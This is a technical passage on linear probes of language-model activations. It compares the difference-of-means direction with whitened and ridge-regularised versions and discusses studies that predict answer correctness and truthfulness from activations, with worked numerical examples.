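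If the activations in each class are also Gaussian, no other rule, even a non-linear one, ranks examples better. The logarithm of the ratio between the two class densities is δᵀ(h − m)/σ², which puts examples in the same order as the score. A theorem in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) implies that logistic regression with unlimited data would find the same direction in this case.

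The direction δ is best if, within each class, the score along δ is uncorrelated with every coordinate perpendicular to δ. Equal variances are sufficient for this but not necessary. If the score is correlated with a perpendicular coordinate, another direction can use that coordinate to cancel some of the noise in the score, as the whitened mean difference does.

### Few settings and few numbers to estimate

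The method uses no optimisation or penalty, so two researchers with the same labelled activations will get the same vector. They only have to choose where to read the activations. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) looks for a direction that separates questions a passage answers from those it doesn't, and computes one candidate for each layer and token position. *COMPASS* (2026) computes a separate δ for every attention head, one of several units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer. It labels each problem by whether the model answered correctly and reads the heads at the last prompt token.

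For a model with d = 4,096, the difference of means requires 4,096 differences between averages. A covariance matrix would have about 8.4 million distinct entries, and many methods that use one need thousands of examples or some shrinkage. Each coordinate's average is computed separately, so adding coordinates doesn't make the existing estimates worse.

δ can still fit noise. Suppose 50 activations have 2,560 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and we randomly label half of the activations successes. The squared length of δ will be about 2,560 × (1/25 + 1/25) = 205. This equals the gap between the average training scores of the two classes, while the standard deviation of the scores within each class is only about 14. The AUC is 1 on the training data and 0.5 on new data.

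### High-variance coordinates

Difference of means weights each coordinate by the gap between its class averages, however noisy that coordinate is. Suppose the first coordinate has a true gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the second has no true gap and a standard deviation of 30. With 50 successes and 50 failures, the estimated gap in the second coordinate has a standard error of 30 × √(2/50) = 6. If the estimated gaps are 1 and 6, the fitted direction is (1, 6). The true gap between the average scores is then 1, but the scores have a standard deviation of about 180, so the AUC is 0.502, compared with 0.760 for the first coordinate alone.

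Collecting more data helps little. With 5,000 examples of each class, the standard error falls to 0.6, and a direction of (1, 0.6) has an AUC of only 0.516. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting works much better in this case. The spurious weight in the smaller sample falls from 6 to 0.2, and the AUC rises to 0.756. This rescaling doesn't help with noise that several coordinates share, because correcting for shared noise requires the full covariance matrix.

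The loss in real models seems to be moderate. *The Confidence Manifold* covers 11 models that read correct and incorrect answers from a dataset, so the label is whether the supplied answer is correct. The difference of means in the raw residual stream had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.91. Projecting the activations onto a few dimensions that covary strongly with the label before computing the means raised the AUC by 0.034 to 0.081.

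### An unequal mix of topics

Anything that differs on average between successes and failures becomes part of δ. Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions and 100 sports questions, and gets 80 and 40 of them right. Geography then makes up 2/3 of the successes but only 1/4 of the failures. If one coordinate encodes only the topic, with a value of 6 for geography and 0 for sports, it averages 4 over the successes and 1.5 over the failures, so its entry in δ is 2.5. A second coordinate that is 0.5 higher for successes within each topic has an entry of only 0.5.

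The topic coordinate helps predict success on the same mix of questions, because geography is easier for this model. On geography questions alone, it cannot distinguish success from failure, and any noise in it has five times the weight of the useful coordinate. Researchers can remove the topic component by computing a separate δ for each topic and averaging them.

Researchers can also balance the data beforehand. Marks and Tegmark studied true and false statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and they chose countries for the false statements with the same frequencies as in the true ones. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might have been true unusually often, and δ would have included a component for China.

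### The name "mass-mean probe"

Many papers call this method mass-mean probing, a name that Marks and Tegmark introduced when they used the difference of means to classify statements as true or false. They adapted the name from the "mass-mean shift" in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which used the difference of means to steer a model toward more truthful answers by adding a vector in that direction to the outputs of selected attention heads.

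They defined two versions of the mass-mean probe. One takes the dot product of the activation with δ. The other first multiplies δ by the inverse covariance matrix, and they recommend it when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A paper that reports results for a "mass-mean probe" may have used either version. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses the name for the plain difference. It applies the method to 25 models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, citing its simplicity and few assumptions.

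### Predicting answers to factual questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed δ at the last token of the question and used it to predict whether six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, would answer correctly. Each model answered at temperature zero after seeing three example questions with answers.

The researchers set aside 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, to choose a layer by three-fold cross-validation. The best layer ranged from 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B to 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They split the remaining questions into five folds, fitted δ on four of them, and tested it on the fifth and on five other sets of questions.

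They compared δ with two other predictors, an assessor and verbalised confidence. An *assessor* is a classifier that uses only the text of the question. Here it was a logistic regression on a numerical summary of the text from a separate OpenAI model, and they trained one for each model on that model's trivia results. For verbalised confidence, they asked each model to state as a percentage how confident it was that it could answer. The table gives AUCs over the six models, with averages calculated from the published figures.

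| Test questions | δ, lowest to highest | δ, average | Assessor, average | Verbalised confidence, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Single arithmetic operations | 0.782–0.858 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
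| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On new trivia questions, the logistic assessor did better than δ for five of the six models, and a non-linear assessor based on decision trees did better for all six, with AUCs of 0.834 to 0.898. When all the questions come from one source, their text can therefore predict success better than one direction in the model's activations. The advantage of δ appears on other kinds of questions. On the four sets between TriviaQA and GSM8K in the table, δ had a higher AUC than both the logistic assessor and verbalised confidence in 22 of 24 cases. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where verbalised confidence reached 0.913 and δ 0.835, and Qwen 2.5 7B on medals.

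The paper reports a lead of 10 to 22 points on birth years, but its table shows a lead of only 6 to 12 points over the better of the two baselines. The appendices add the decision-tree assessors but no other probe on activations, so the study does not show whether a whitened direction or a logistic probe would have predicted success better than δ.

The questions that some models answered with "I don't know" had the lowest scores. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers about birth years were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Its high-scoring wrong answers included near misses, such as 1961 instead of the expected 1962 for the painter Kazimir Malevich. This suggests that δ partly measures how familiar a subject is to the model. Familiarity helps predict success, but a model can be familiar with a person without knowing their exact birth year.

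The ranking transferred to new kinds of questions much better than the threshold did. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUC of 0.840 on city questions, but a threshold chosen on trivia gave only 50% accuracy, probably because almost all city questions scored on the same side of it. Fitting both the direction and the threshold on city questions raised accuracy to 77%. Yes-or-no predictions on a new task therefore require some labelled examples from that task, even if δ already ranks its questions well.

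### The failure on GSM8K

The trivia direction performed close to chance on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, but it had an average AUC of 0.83 on questions such as "What is 927 plus 855?" Arithmetic alone therefore can't explain the failure on GSM8K, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness have different directions. GSM8K questions are word problems that require several steps, while the arithmetic set ranges from 5 plus 2 to 531 times 955, so its questions may differ much more obviously in difficulty.

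The prompt may also have contributed. Its three GSM8K examples give the final number after each question without any working. The models got only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems right, so the labels mostly describe whether a model can solve a word problem without writing any steps. Success with written reasoning could relate differently to the activations.

The activations did contain some information about success on GSM8K. A direction fitted on GSM8K classified 65% to 67% of the problems correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. These percentages are presumably averages of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, because always predicting failure would give a plain accuracy of up to 89%. Choosing the best layer for GSM8K raised the trivia direction's AUC to between 0.548 and 0.678, but this selection inflates the figures.

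Directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles, with cities and notable people the main exception. We would expect this if each δ contains a large component specific to its dataset, like the topic component in the geography example. TriviaQA covers many topics, which may be why its direction transferred best.

### Sample size and linearity

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also varied the number of trivia questions used to compute δ, repeating each size ten times. δ performed well with as few as 160 questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the full training set of 48,540. These counts don't include the 10,000 labelled questions used to choose the layer, so someone with only 160 labelled questions would have much less evidence for choosing the layer.

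The researchers argue that this efficiency supports a linear representation of correctness, because a complicated non-linear signal would probably require more data. A calculation shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the signal is perfectly linear, the best possible AUC is 0.80, and the activations vary equally in k uncorrelated directions with a standard deviation of 1. With n examples, half of them successes, sampling errors add about 4k/n to the squared length of δ, and the expected result is roughly

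AUC ≈ Φ(D² / √(2(D² + 4k/n))),

where D is the true length of δ, here 1.19.

| Directions of variation (k) | n = 160 | n = 2,560 | n = 48,540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The signal is equally linear in both rows, but only the second resembles the published result. Fast learning therefore suggests that most of the variation in the activations lies in a few directions. It provides little evidence about whether the boundary between success and failure is straight.

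A non-linear signal doesn't necessarily slow the method down either. If a model succeeds when some coordinate is very high or very low and fails when it is near the middle, the two classes have the same average, and no amount of data will make δ useful. If the activations also contain a linear signal, δ will capture that part quickly and then stop improving, which also produces an early plateau. The researchers acknowledge that a non-linear classifier might predict success better.

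*The Confidence Manifold* compares linear and non-linear classifiers on the same activations, using correct and incorrect answers from a dataset. In 9 models, nearest neighbours, a kernel support vector machine and several other classifiers had AUCs within 0.02 of a linear probe's. Splitting each class into two or three clusters lowered the AUC by 0.013 to 0.024, which suggests that each class forms a single cluster.

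But these classifiers used only a few dimensions, selected for their linear relationship with the label. The selection would probably have discarded any dimension with only a non-linear relationship to the label, so the test mainly shows that the selected dimensions contain little additional non-linear information. It also doesn't show whether the same is true when the label is a model's own success.

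### Fifty labelled questions

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a difference of means from just 50 multiple-choice science questions. Their label is whether a supplied answer option is correct. They appended each option to its question separately, read the activation at the last token and scaled it to length 1. For each question, they subtracted the average activation of the wrong options from the correct option's activation, then averaged these differences over the 50 questions.

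Comparing options within each question removes everything they share, including the topic. This method can't be used at the end of the prompt, where all attempts share one activation. When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the activation for an empty answer instead of those for wrong options, the direction mostly encoded the presence of an answer. With the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, that direction picked the right option for 27.6% of the questions, compared with 66.5% for the direction based on wrong options and 44.4% for choosing the option the model rated most probable.

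The researchers measured AUC on only one model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, using 500 correct and 1,499 incorrect options. The direction had an AUC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's log-probability of the option. The average scores of the two classes differed by 0.034, with a standard deviation of about 0.048, so d′ is about 0.71 and the Gaussian formula gives an AUC of 0.69. The two distributions overlap heavily, and the researchers do not consider the score reliable enough to use on its own.

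The paper also claims that the correct option scored above all three wrong ones in 69.3% of questions, and that guessing would get 33.3%. Guessing among four options would get 25%, and the reported accuracy for this model is 61.1%. The 69.3% is probably the AUC misread as an accuracy.

Using 100 questions instead of 50 did not improve accuracy, and a logistic probe trained on the same 50 questions was within 2.1 percentage points of the difference of means in every comparison. The researchers attribute the early plateau to a high signal-to-noise ratio of 8 to 15, which they calculate by dividing the length of the average difference by the typical standard deviation of one coordinate. But the length combines the errors in all the coordinates, so noise alone can make the ratio large. For Qwen's 1,536 coordinates, averaging 50 differences of pure noise would give a ratio of at least √(1,536/50)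 ≈ 5.5, compared with the 8.4 to 9.0 reported for this model.

The science direction worked fairly well on other factual multiple-choice questions. In the three smaller models, its accuracy on biology was 5 to 20 percentage points higher than log-probability's. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, its accuracy was 11 to 27 points lower.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried the direction on answers a model had written itself. The model generated five answers to each of a set of TriviaQA questions, and the researchers used the direction to score them and selected the highest-scoring one. The selected answers were correct 35.3% of the time, slightly less often than the 36.0% from greedy decoding. Selecting a correct answer whenever the five included one would have reached 46.7%. The researchers attribute the result to the difference in format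 between short answer options and longer generated replies. They suggest fitting the direction on answers in the same format as those it will score, but they did not test this.

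## Whitening the mean difference

The whitened mean difference, Σ⁻¹δ, corrects the difference of means, δ, for the noise covariance, Σ. If we knew δ and Σ exactly, no other direction would have a higher d′. But researchers have to estimate both, often from fewer examples than there are coordinates, and the estimation errors can lower d′ by more than the correction raises it.

### Two derivations

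Doubling w doesn't change d′ = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw), so we can fix the gap wᵀδ at 1 and look for the direction with the smallest variance wᵀΣw. At the minimum, no small change to w that keeps the gap at 1 can reduce the variance. This requires the gradient of the variance, 2Σw, to be a multiple of the gradient of the gap, which is δ. Therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ.

Substituting Σ⁻¹δ into the formula gives the highest possible separation, D = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the Mahalanobis distance between the two averages. This holds even if the activations aren't Gaussian. If they are Gaussian and both classes have the same covariance, Σ⁻¹δ also gives the highest AUC of any rule, linear or not, and logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction.

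We can also get there from the earlier result that δ is the best direction when all coordinates have equal variance and no correlations. *Whitening* puts activations into that form. It multiplies each activation by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse of the matrix square root of Σ, to give z = Σ^(−1/2)h. The whitened activations have the identity matrix as their within-class covariance, so the best direction for them is their own difference of means, Σ^(−1/2)δ. The score of an example is then

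(Σ^(−1/2)δ)ᵀz = δᵀΣ^(−1/2)Σ^(−1/2)h = (Σ⁻¹δ)ᵀh.

Marks and Tegmark interpret the covariance-corrected version of their probe in this way.

The vector Σ^(−1/2)δ applies to whitened activations z, while raw activations h need Σ⁻¹δ. The two vectors are easy to mix up because both have d entries, so the code runs without an error even with the wrong one. One way to check is to score a few examples with both (Σ^(−1/2)δ)ᵀz and (Σ⁻¹δ)ᵀh, which should agree up to rounding.

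Suppose the mean difference is δ = (2, 1) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 9 and 0.25. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, so δ becomes (0.67, 2). The table shows the results of applying each vector to raw activations when the scores are Gaussian.

| Vector | Entries | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | (2, 1) | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Σ^(−1/2)δ | (0.67, 2) | 1.49 | 0.85 |
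| Σ⁻¹δ | (0.22, 4) | 2.11 | 0.93 |

Σ⁻¹δ lies about 60 degrees from δ. Most of its weight is on the second coordinate, where the means differ less but there is much less noise.

Whitening can also use a coordinate that contains no information about success on its own. Suppose both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and only the first has a different mean in each class, so δ = (1, 0). The difference of means ignores the second coordinate and gets an AUC of 0.76. The whitened direction is proportional to (1, −0.9). Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate cancels noise that the two share, so the variance of the score falls from 1 to 0.19 and the AUC rises to 0.95. Marks and Tegmark describe the same effect for a model that represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that aren't at right angles. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ tilts the probe so that the unrelated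 feature interferes less.

### Within-class and total covariance

Software often computes the covariance of all the activations together, which also includes the gap between the classes. If a share π of the examples are successes, this total covariance is

T = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ,

where Σ weights the covariance of each class by its share of the examples. Multiplying Σ⁻¹δ by T gives

TΣ⁻¹δ = δ + π(1 − π)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)δ = (1 + π(1 − π)D²)δ.

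T⁻¹δ is therefore Σ⁻¹δ divided by a positive number, so the two directions rank examples identically. In the example with δ = (2, 1) and equally common classes, T has variances of 10 and 0.5 and a covariance of 0.5. T⁻¹δ is then (0.105, 1.895) and Σ⁻¹δ is (0.222, 4). In both vectors, the second entry is 18 times the first.

This equality requires both matrices to be invertible. It still holds if we add the same multiple of the identity to both, but most other adjustments break it. For example, if we keep only the variances and ignore the correlation, T gives (0.2, 2), whose second entry is only 10 times the first. The total variance of the second coordinate is twice its within-class variance because it includes the difference between successes and failures as if it were noise. Within-class covariance is safer whenever the method involves an approximation.

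The weights given to the two class covariances also matter when the classes differ in both size and covariance. The d′ that determines AUC uses the plain average of the two covariances, while the usual pooled estimate weights them by the number of examples. For a model that succeeds on 90% of questions, the pooled estimate mostly reflects the covariance of the successes.

### Errors in low-variance coordinates

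Dividing by a small variance magnifies any error in the estimated gap. For example, the variances might still be 9 and 0.25, with a true δ of (2, 0) and an estimate of (2, 0.2). The raw estimate gives the second coordinate a tenth of the weight of the first, so the error has almost no effect and the AUC is 0.68. Whitening turns the estimate into (0.22, 0.8), which gives the uninformative coordinate 3.6 times the weight of the useful one and lowers the AUC to 0.66.

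The loss is small with one bad coordinate, but activations have thousands. After whitening, activations vary equally in all d directions, so the earlier formula for sampling errors in δ applies with k, the number of directions of variation, equal to d. If Σ is known exactly, the expected result for n examples is roughly

d′ ≈ D² / √(D² + 4d/n).

On the trivia questions, estimating δ took few examples because most of the variation seemed to lie in a few directions, but whitening removes this advantage.

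Estimating Σ from the same n examples multiplies d′ by a further √(1 − d/n), in the standard approximation for Gaussian activations with more examples than coordinates. The inverse of an estimated covariance gives too much weight to directions whose variance was underestimated by chance. The table uses d = 4,096 and D = 2, for which the best possible AUC is 0.921.

| Examples | AUC, Σ known | AUC, Σ estimated |
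|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.853 | 0.672 |
| 10,000 | 0.883 | 0.820 |
| 20,000 | 0.901 | 0.875 |
| 100,000 | 0.917 | 0.913 |

With 5,000 examples, estimating the covariance does more damage than estimating the gaps. By 100,000, neither matters much.

### Fewer examples than coordinates

The usual estimate of Σ subtracts each class average from the examples of that class and averages the products of what remains:

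Σ̂ = (1/(n − 2)) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where xᵢ is example i minus the average of its class. These deviations span at most n − 2 dimensions. In Di Cicco's data, with about 355 training problems and 2,560 coordinates, Σ̂ therefore has at least 2,207 directions at right angles to one another with an estimated variance of zero. A matrix like this is *singular*, which means that it has no inverse.

Adding a small multiple of the identity, λI, makes the inverse exist again. A tiny example shows what happens as this *ridge* vanishes. Take two successes, (4, 1, 0.1) and (0, 1, 0.1), and two failures, (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0). The difference of means is (1, 1, 0.1), and the estimated variances are 4, 4 and 0, with no correlations. The direction is

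(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹δ = (1/(4 + λ), 1/(4 + λ), 0.1/λ).

With λ = 1 this is (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), which puts three of the four training pairs in the right order. With λ = 0.01 it is about (0.25, 0.25, 10), which orders all four correctly. As λ approaches 0, only the third coordinate affects the ranking, so both successes have the same score, and so do both failures. The direction then separates the training data perfectly, but this rests on a gap of 0.1 in the third coordinate, and four examples are too few to estimate that coordinate's variance reliably.

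In general, the direction tends to the part of δ that lies outside the span of the within-class deviations. If this part isn't zero, all training successes get the same score and all training failures get a different one, so the training AUC is 1. How well the direction works on new data depends on how much real signal this part contains.

More data can even make the vanishing-ridge direction worse. Suppose the coordinates are independent and have equal variance, so that whitening is unnecessary, and again let d = 4,096 and D = 2. The vanishing-ridge direction then has a d′ of about √(1 − n/d) times that of the plain difference of means. Its AUC falls from about 0.71 with 1,000 examples to 0.56 with 4,000, because the deviations then span nearly the whole space and little of δ lies outside their span. Over the same range, the AUC of the plain difference of means rises from 0.73 to 0.84.

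A common workaround, the pseudo-inverse, inverts only the non-zero variances and ignores the remaining directions. Applied to Σ̂, it discards the part of δ outside the span, which the vanishing ridge keeps. Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, found a related fault in a published family of methods that reduce the number of dimensions before classifying. With equally many examples per class, their truncated pseudo-inverse removed the whole subspace containing the differences between classes. Rounding errors then influenced the result, so running the same computation with a different number of processor threads changed the accuracy by up to 12 percentage points, and by 57 points for a variant whose matrix should have been exactly zero. Replacing the pseudo-inverse with a ridge removed this sensitivity and improved on the best original variant in 45 of 48 settings.

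The problem also occurs in correct implementations. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, studied two Gaussian classes when the number of variables grows faster than the number of observations. Under broad conditions, a rule that treats all the variables as independent greatly outperforms the estimated Σ⁻¹δ, which can be no better than guessing. They also introduced intermediate rules that keep some of the correlations.

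### Ridge and shrinkage

A ridge that doesn't vanish is the simplest remedy:

w = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹δ.

The ridge divides the component of δ along each eigenvector of Σ̂ by e + λ instead of e, where e is the variance of the activations along that eigenvector. Where e is much larger than λ, this is almost full whitening. Where e is much smaller, the components are all divided by about λ, so they keep their relative sizes. With a very large λ, this applies to every component, and the result is close to the difference of means, up to scale.

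The following table applies several ridges to the two examples with variances of 9 and 0.25. The average variance is about 4.6.

| λ | AUC, δ = (2, 1) known exactly | AUC, δ = (2, 0) estimated as (2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full whitening) | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| very large (plain δ) | 0.72 | 0.68 |

A ridge of 0.5 keeps most of the gain from whitening in the first example and avoids most of the loss in the second. A ridge equal to the average variance is too strong for the first example, where the estimates contain no errors.

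With fewer examples than coordinates, the computation doesn't need the d × d matrix at all. If X is the matrix whose n rows are the deviations xᵢ, then

w = (1/λ)[δ − Xᵀ(XXᵀ + (n − 2)λI)⁻¹Xδ].

For Di Cicco's data, this means solving a system with 355 rows instead of 2,560.

*Shrinkage* is another way to write the same family of directions. It mixes the estimated covariance with a spherical one that has the same average variance, τ:

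Σ_γ = (1 − γ)Σ̂ + γτI, with τ = tr(Σ̂)/d,

where tr adds up the variances of all d coordinates. Dividing by 1 − γ, which doesn't affect the ranking, turns this into a ridge with λ = γτ/(1 − γ). A γ of 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.11τ, and a γ of 0.5 to λ = τ. Expressing λ in units of τ matters because models scale their activations very differently.

Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula in 2004 that chooses γ without cross-validation:

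γ = min{1, Σᵢ‖xᵢxᵢᵀ − Σ̂‖² / (n²‖Σ̂ − τI‖²)},

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The numerator estimates the sampling error in Σ̂, and the denominator measures how far Σ̂ is from spherical. Noisy estimates therefore get more shrinkage, and so do estimates that were nearly spherical anyway.

The Ledoit–Wolf formula chooses λ to minimise the expected error in the covariance, not the error in the ranking of examples. *A Direct Approach to Sparse Discriminant Analysis in Ultra-high Dimensions* points out that a better estimate of Σ⁻¹ doesn't necessarily lead to a better classifier. One reason is that the direction also depends on δ, and using the exact covariance would still magnify errors in δ. Choosing λ by cross-validated AUC within the training data optimises the ranking directly but requires repeated fits.

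### Leading principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most. Keeping the top k of them and whitening only within these gives

w = Σⱼ (vⱼᵀδ / eⱼ)vⱼ, summed over j = 1 to k,

where vⱼ is the j-th principal direction and eⱼ is its variance. The ridge reduces the influence of low-variance directions gradually, while PCA removes them altogether. This avoids division by tiny variances, and k can be small enough for a few hundred examples.

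Keeping just the high-variance directions works only if the signal lies in them. In the example with δ = (2, 1), keeping the top direction leaves only the noisy first coordinate, which has an AUC of 0.68. The discarded second coordinate would have reached 0.92 on its own.

After Marks and Tegmark removed the top few components from activations for simple true and false statements, logistic probes could extract almost no information about truth from the rest. This was a favourable case because the statements varied in little besides truth. In less uniform datasets, the top components often captured other things, such as sentence structure. Activations labelled by a model's success on varied questions may be more like those datasets.

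Vogelstein, Bridgeford and colleagues (2017), in *Geometric Dimensionality Reduction for Subsequent Classification*, simulated 100 examples with 1,000 coordinates in which the noisiest coordinates contained the least signal. When they used the top three components of the within-class covariance, classification was no better than chance. Components of the total covariance did fairly well because total covariance includes the gap between the classes, so they captured some of the useful directions. This is a reason to prefer total covariance for choosing components, even though within-class covariance is better for whitening them. Vogelstein and colleagues instead add δ itself to the retained directions so that the projection can't discard it. Their classifier then came close to the best possible one.

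### Diagonal whitening

Diagonal whitening uses the variance of each coordinate and ignores all correlations:

wⱼ = δⱼ / σⱼ²,

where σⱼ² is the within-class variance of coordinate j. It is equivalent to *standardising* the activations, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, and then taking the difference of means. The equivalence has the same trap as full whitening. The difference of means of the standardised data is δⱼ/σⱼ, and raw activations need a second division by σⱼ.

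The method estimates one variance per coordinate instead of a full covariance matrix. With 100 examples, each variance has a standard error of about 14% of its value, and this error doesn't increase with d. This is an extreme form of regularisation, according to University of Oxford lecture notes. Bickel and Levina found that this method, known as the independence rule, outperforms full whitening in high dimensions.

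Diagonal whitening can't cancel noise shared between coordinates. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, both coordinates have a variance of 1, so diagonal whitening leaves δ unchanged and the AUC stays at 0.76, whereas full whitening raises it to 0.95. Diagonal whitening also depends on the coordinate system, so rotating all the activations would change its ranking but not the ranking from full whitening.

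Small errors in the class averages also add up across features. Fan and Fan showed in *Annealed Independence Rules* that, with enough uninformative features, these errors can make even the independence rule do as badly as random guessing, and that the same is true of almost every linear rule. Solving this problem requires more examples or fewer directions, since better covariance estimates don't make the class averages more accurate.

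### The best ridge on real activations

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the range from strong whitening to plain δ in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used 13 ridges from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, with δ as the end point, and read activations at the last token of each text, from a layer about 44% of the way through each model. Their labels describe the text, not the model's success. One set marks answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, as true or false, and the other marks Yelp reviews as positive or negative.

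The truthfulness data had 2,944 answers to 408 questions for fitting the directions and 2,938 answers to the remaining questions for testing them. The sentiment data had 1,000 reviews for fitting and 1,000 for testing. Every case had fewer examples than coordinates, so Σ̂ was singular.

| Model | Label | Highest test AUC | Ridges within one standard error of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Truthfulness | 0.960 | τ to 3τ |
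| Qwen3.5 9B | Truthfulness | 0.961 | τ |
| Gemma 3 12B | Truthfulness | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentiment | 0.981 | 3τ |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Sentiment | 0.966 | 3τ |
| Gemma 3 12B | Sentiment | 0.978 | τ |

Plain δ reached AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.89. This is a much larger loss than in *The Confidence Manifold*, where projecting onto a few selected dimensions before taking the difference of means added at most 0.081. Gemma had the lowest AUCs, 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment. A large component of its δ contains almost no information about the label, as we would expect if a few high-variance directions dominate the estimate. The ridge raised Gemma's d′ for truthfulness, calculated from the AUCs, from about 0.34 to 2.6.

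The ridge λ needs to be roughly the right size, but its exact value matters less. In one run with Llama, raising λ from τ to 10τ lowered the AUC for truthfulness by only 0.0065. The right size depends on the model's average variance τ, which is about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A fixed λ of 1 would therefore give almost plain δ in Llama and very strong whitening in Gemma.

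Selecting λ on the test data explains little of the advantage. When Sadeghi and Becker chose λ on half of the test data and evaluated on the other half, the AUC was still 0.957 to 0.983. The best λ for truthfulness was also at or just below τ at all ten depths they tested in each model.

The best ridge varies, though. For sentiment, they repeated the test using only the first 24 words of each review followed by "Overall, the experience was", which provides less evidence of sentiment. The best ridge rose to 32τ in Llama and to between 3τ and 10τ in the other two models. τ is a reasonable starting point, and a search from 0.1τ to 100τ would cover all of these cases.

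Sadeghi and Becker also fitted ridge directions to labels based on each model's answers. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions from PopQA, took one greedy answer and five randomly sampled ones, and counted a question as a success if any of the six was correct. They read the activation at the last prompt token and chose the ridge by cross-validation. For every model, the chosen ridge was 3τ in at least one of the two folds and up to 32τ in the other. The AUCs were 0.915 for Llama, 0.945 for Qwen and 0.933 for Gemma.

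These figures mostly reflect how well the direction separates questions a model declines from questions it can answer, because the prompt allowed "I don't know" and the greedy answer was an abstention in 68% to 92% of the failures. When Sadeghi and Becker left out the abstentions and looked for wrong greedy answers that a random attempt had corrected, the AUCs were only 0.61 to 0.64. They varied the ridge over its whole range only for truthfulness and sentiment, so the large advantage over δ may not carry over to predicting success.

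The paper also gives an AUC of 0.877 for Qwen on what it describes as the same labels. The two folds used different ridges, so their scores may have been on different scales. If so, pooling them into one AUC could explain the lower figure, but the paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

### Sample size and the choice of model

In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how whitening depends on sample size in a much smaller space than that of raw activations. They trained a logistic probe on the last prompt token's activations at every layer, then whitened the vector of probe outputs, which has one number per layer. Whitening this vector means choosing a weight for each layer's probe. They compared this with a plain average of the outputs, which weights every layer equally and so differs from the difference of means.

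Guo and colleagues compared whitened weights with the simple average on six models and three datasets of statements labelled true or false. With all the training data, the two methods' AUCs were within 0.0072 of each other in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. The mean AUC was 0.896 with whitening and 0.897 with the simple average.

They then refitted the whitened weights on one sixteenth of the training data, keeping the layer probes unchanged. This left 2.6 to 28 covariance entries to estimate for every example of the rarer class. Without shrinkage, the whitened weights did worse than the simple average in all 18 combinations, by 0.002 to 0.092. Yet whitening appeared more useful on the training data than before, with its estimated gain in d′ over the simple average rising from 2–12% to 12–59%.

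Shrinkage removed most of the damage. With the best amount of shrinkage for each combination, the whitened weights stayed within 0.0058 of the simple average. Guo and colleagues chose that amount by its held-out AUC, so this is a best case, not what a user would get from a fixed rule. The chosen γ ranged from 0.55 to 1 on the reduced data and from 0.15 to 1 on the full data, so smaller samples generally needed more shrinkage.

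Whitening would have helped little here even with plenty of data. Differences between the layers do separate true from false statements, but they are strongly correlated with the simple average, so they add little to it. Guo and colleagues calculated that without this correlation the best weights would have had a d′ 1.33 to 4.93 times that of the average. We shouldn't expect the same redundancy in raw activations, where equal weights have no special meaning and Sadeghi and Becker found a large benefit from a ridge.

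The benefit also depends on the model. Qu also compared Ledoit–Wolf whitening with the nearest-centroid rule, the multi-class version of the difference of means. Both methods assigned texts to categories, such as topics or types of customer request, using vectors that summarise each text and 2 to 10 labelled examples per category. Whitening raised accuracy in all 16 settings with E5-Mistral, which is built from a language model that generates text, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. It lowered accuracy in all 16 settings with BGE-large, an encoder that reads a text in both directions. With five examples of each of 77 types of banking request, whitening raised E5-Mistral's accuracy from 60.2% to 76.0% and lowered BGE-large's from 84.6% to 82.1%.

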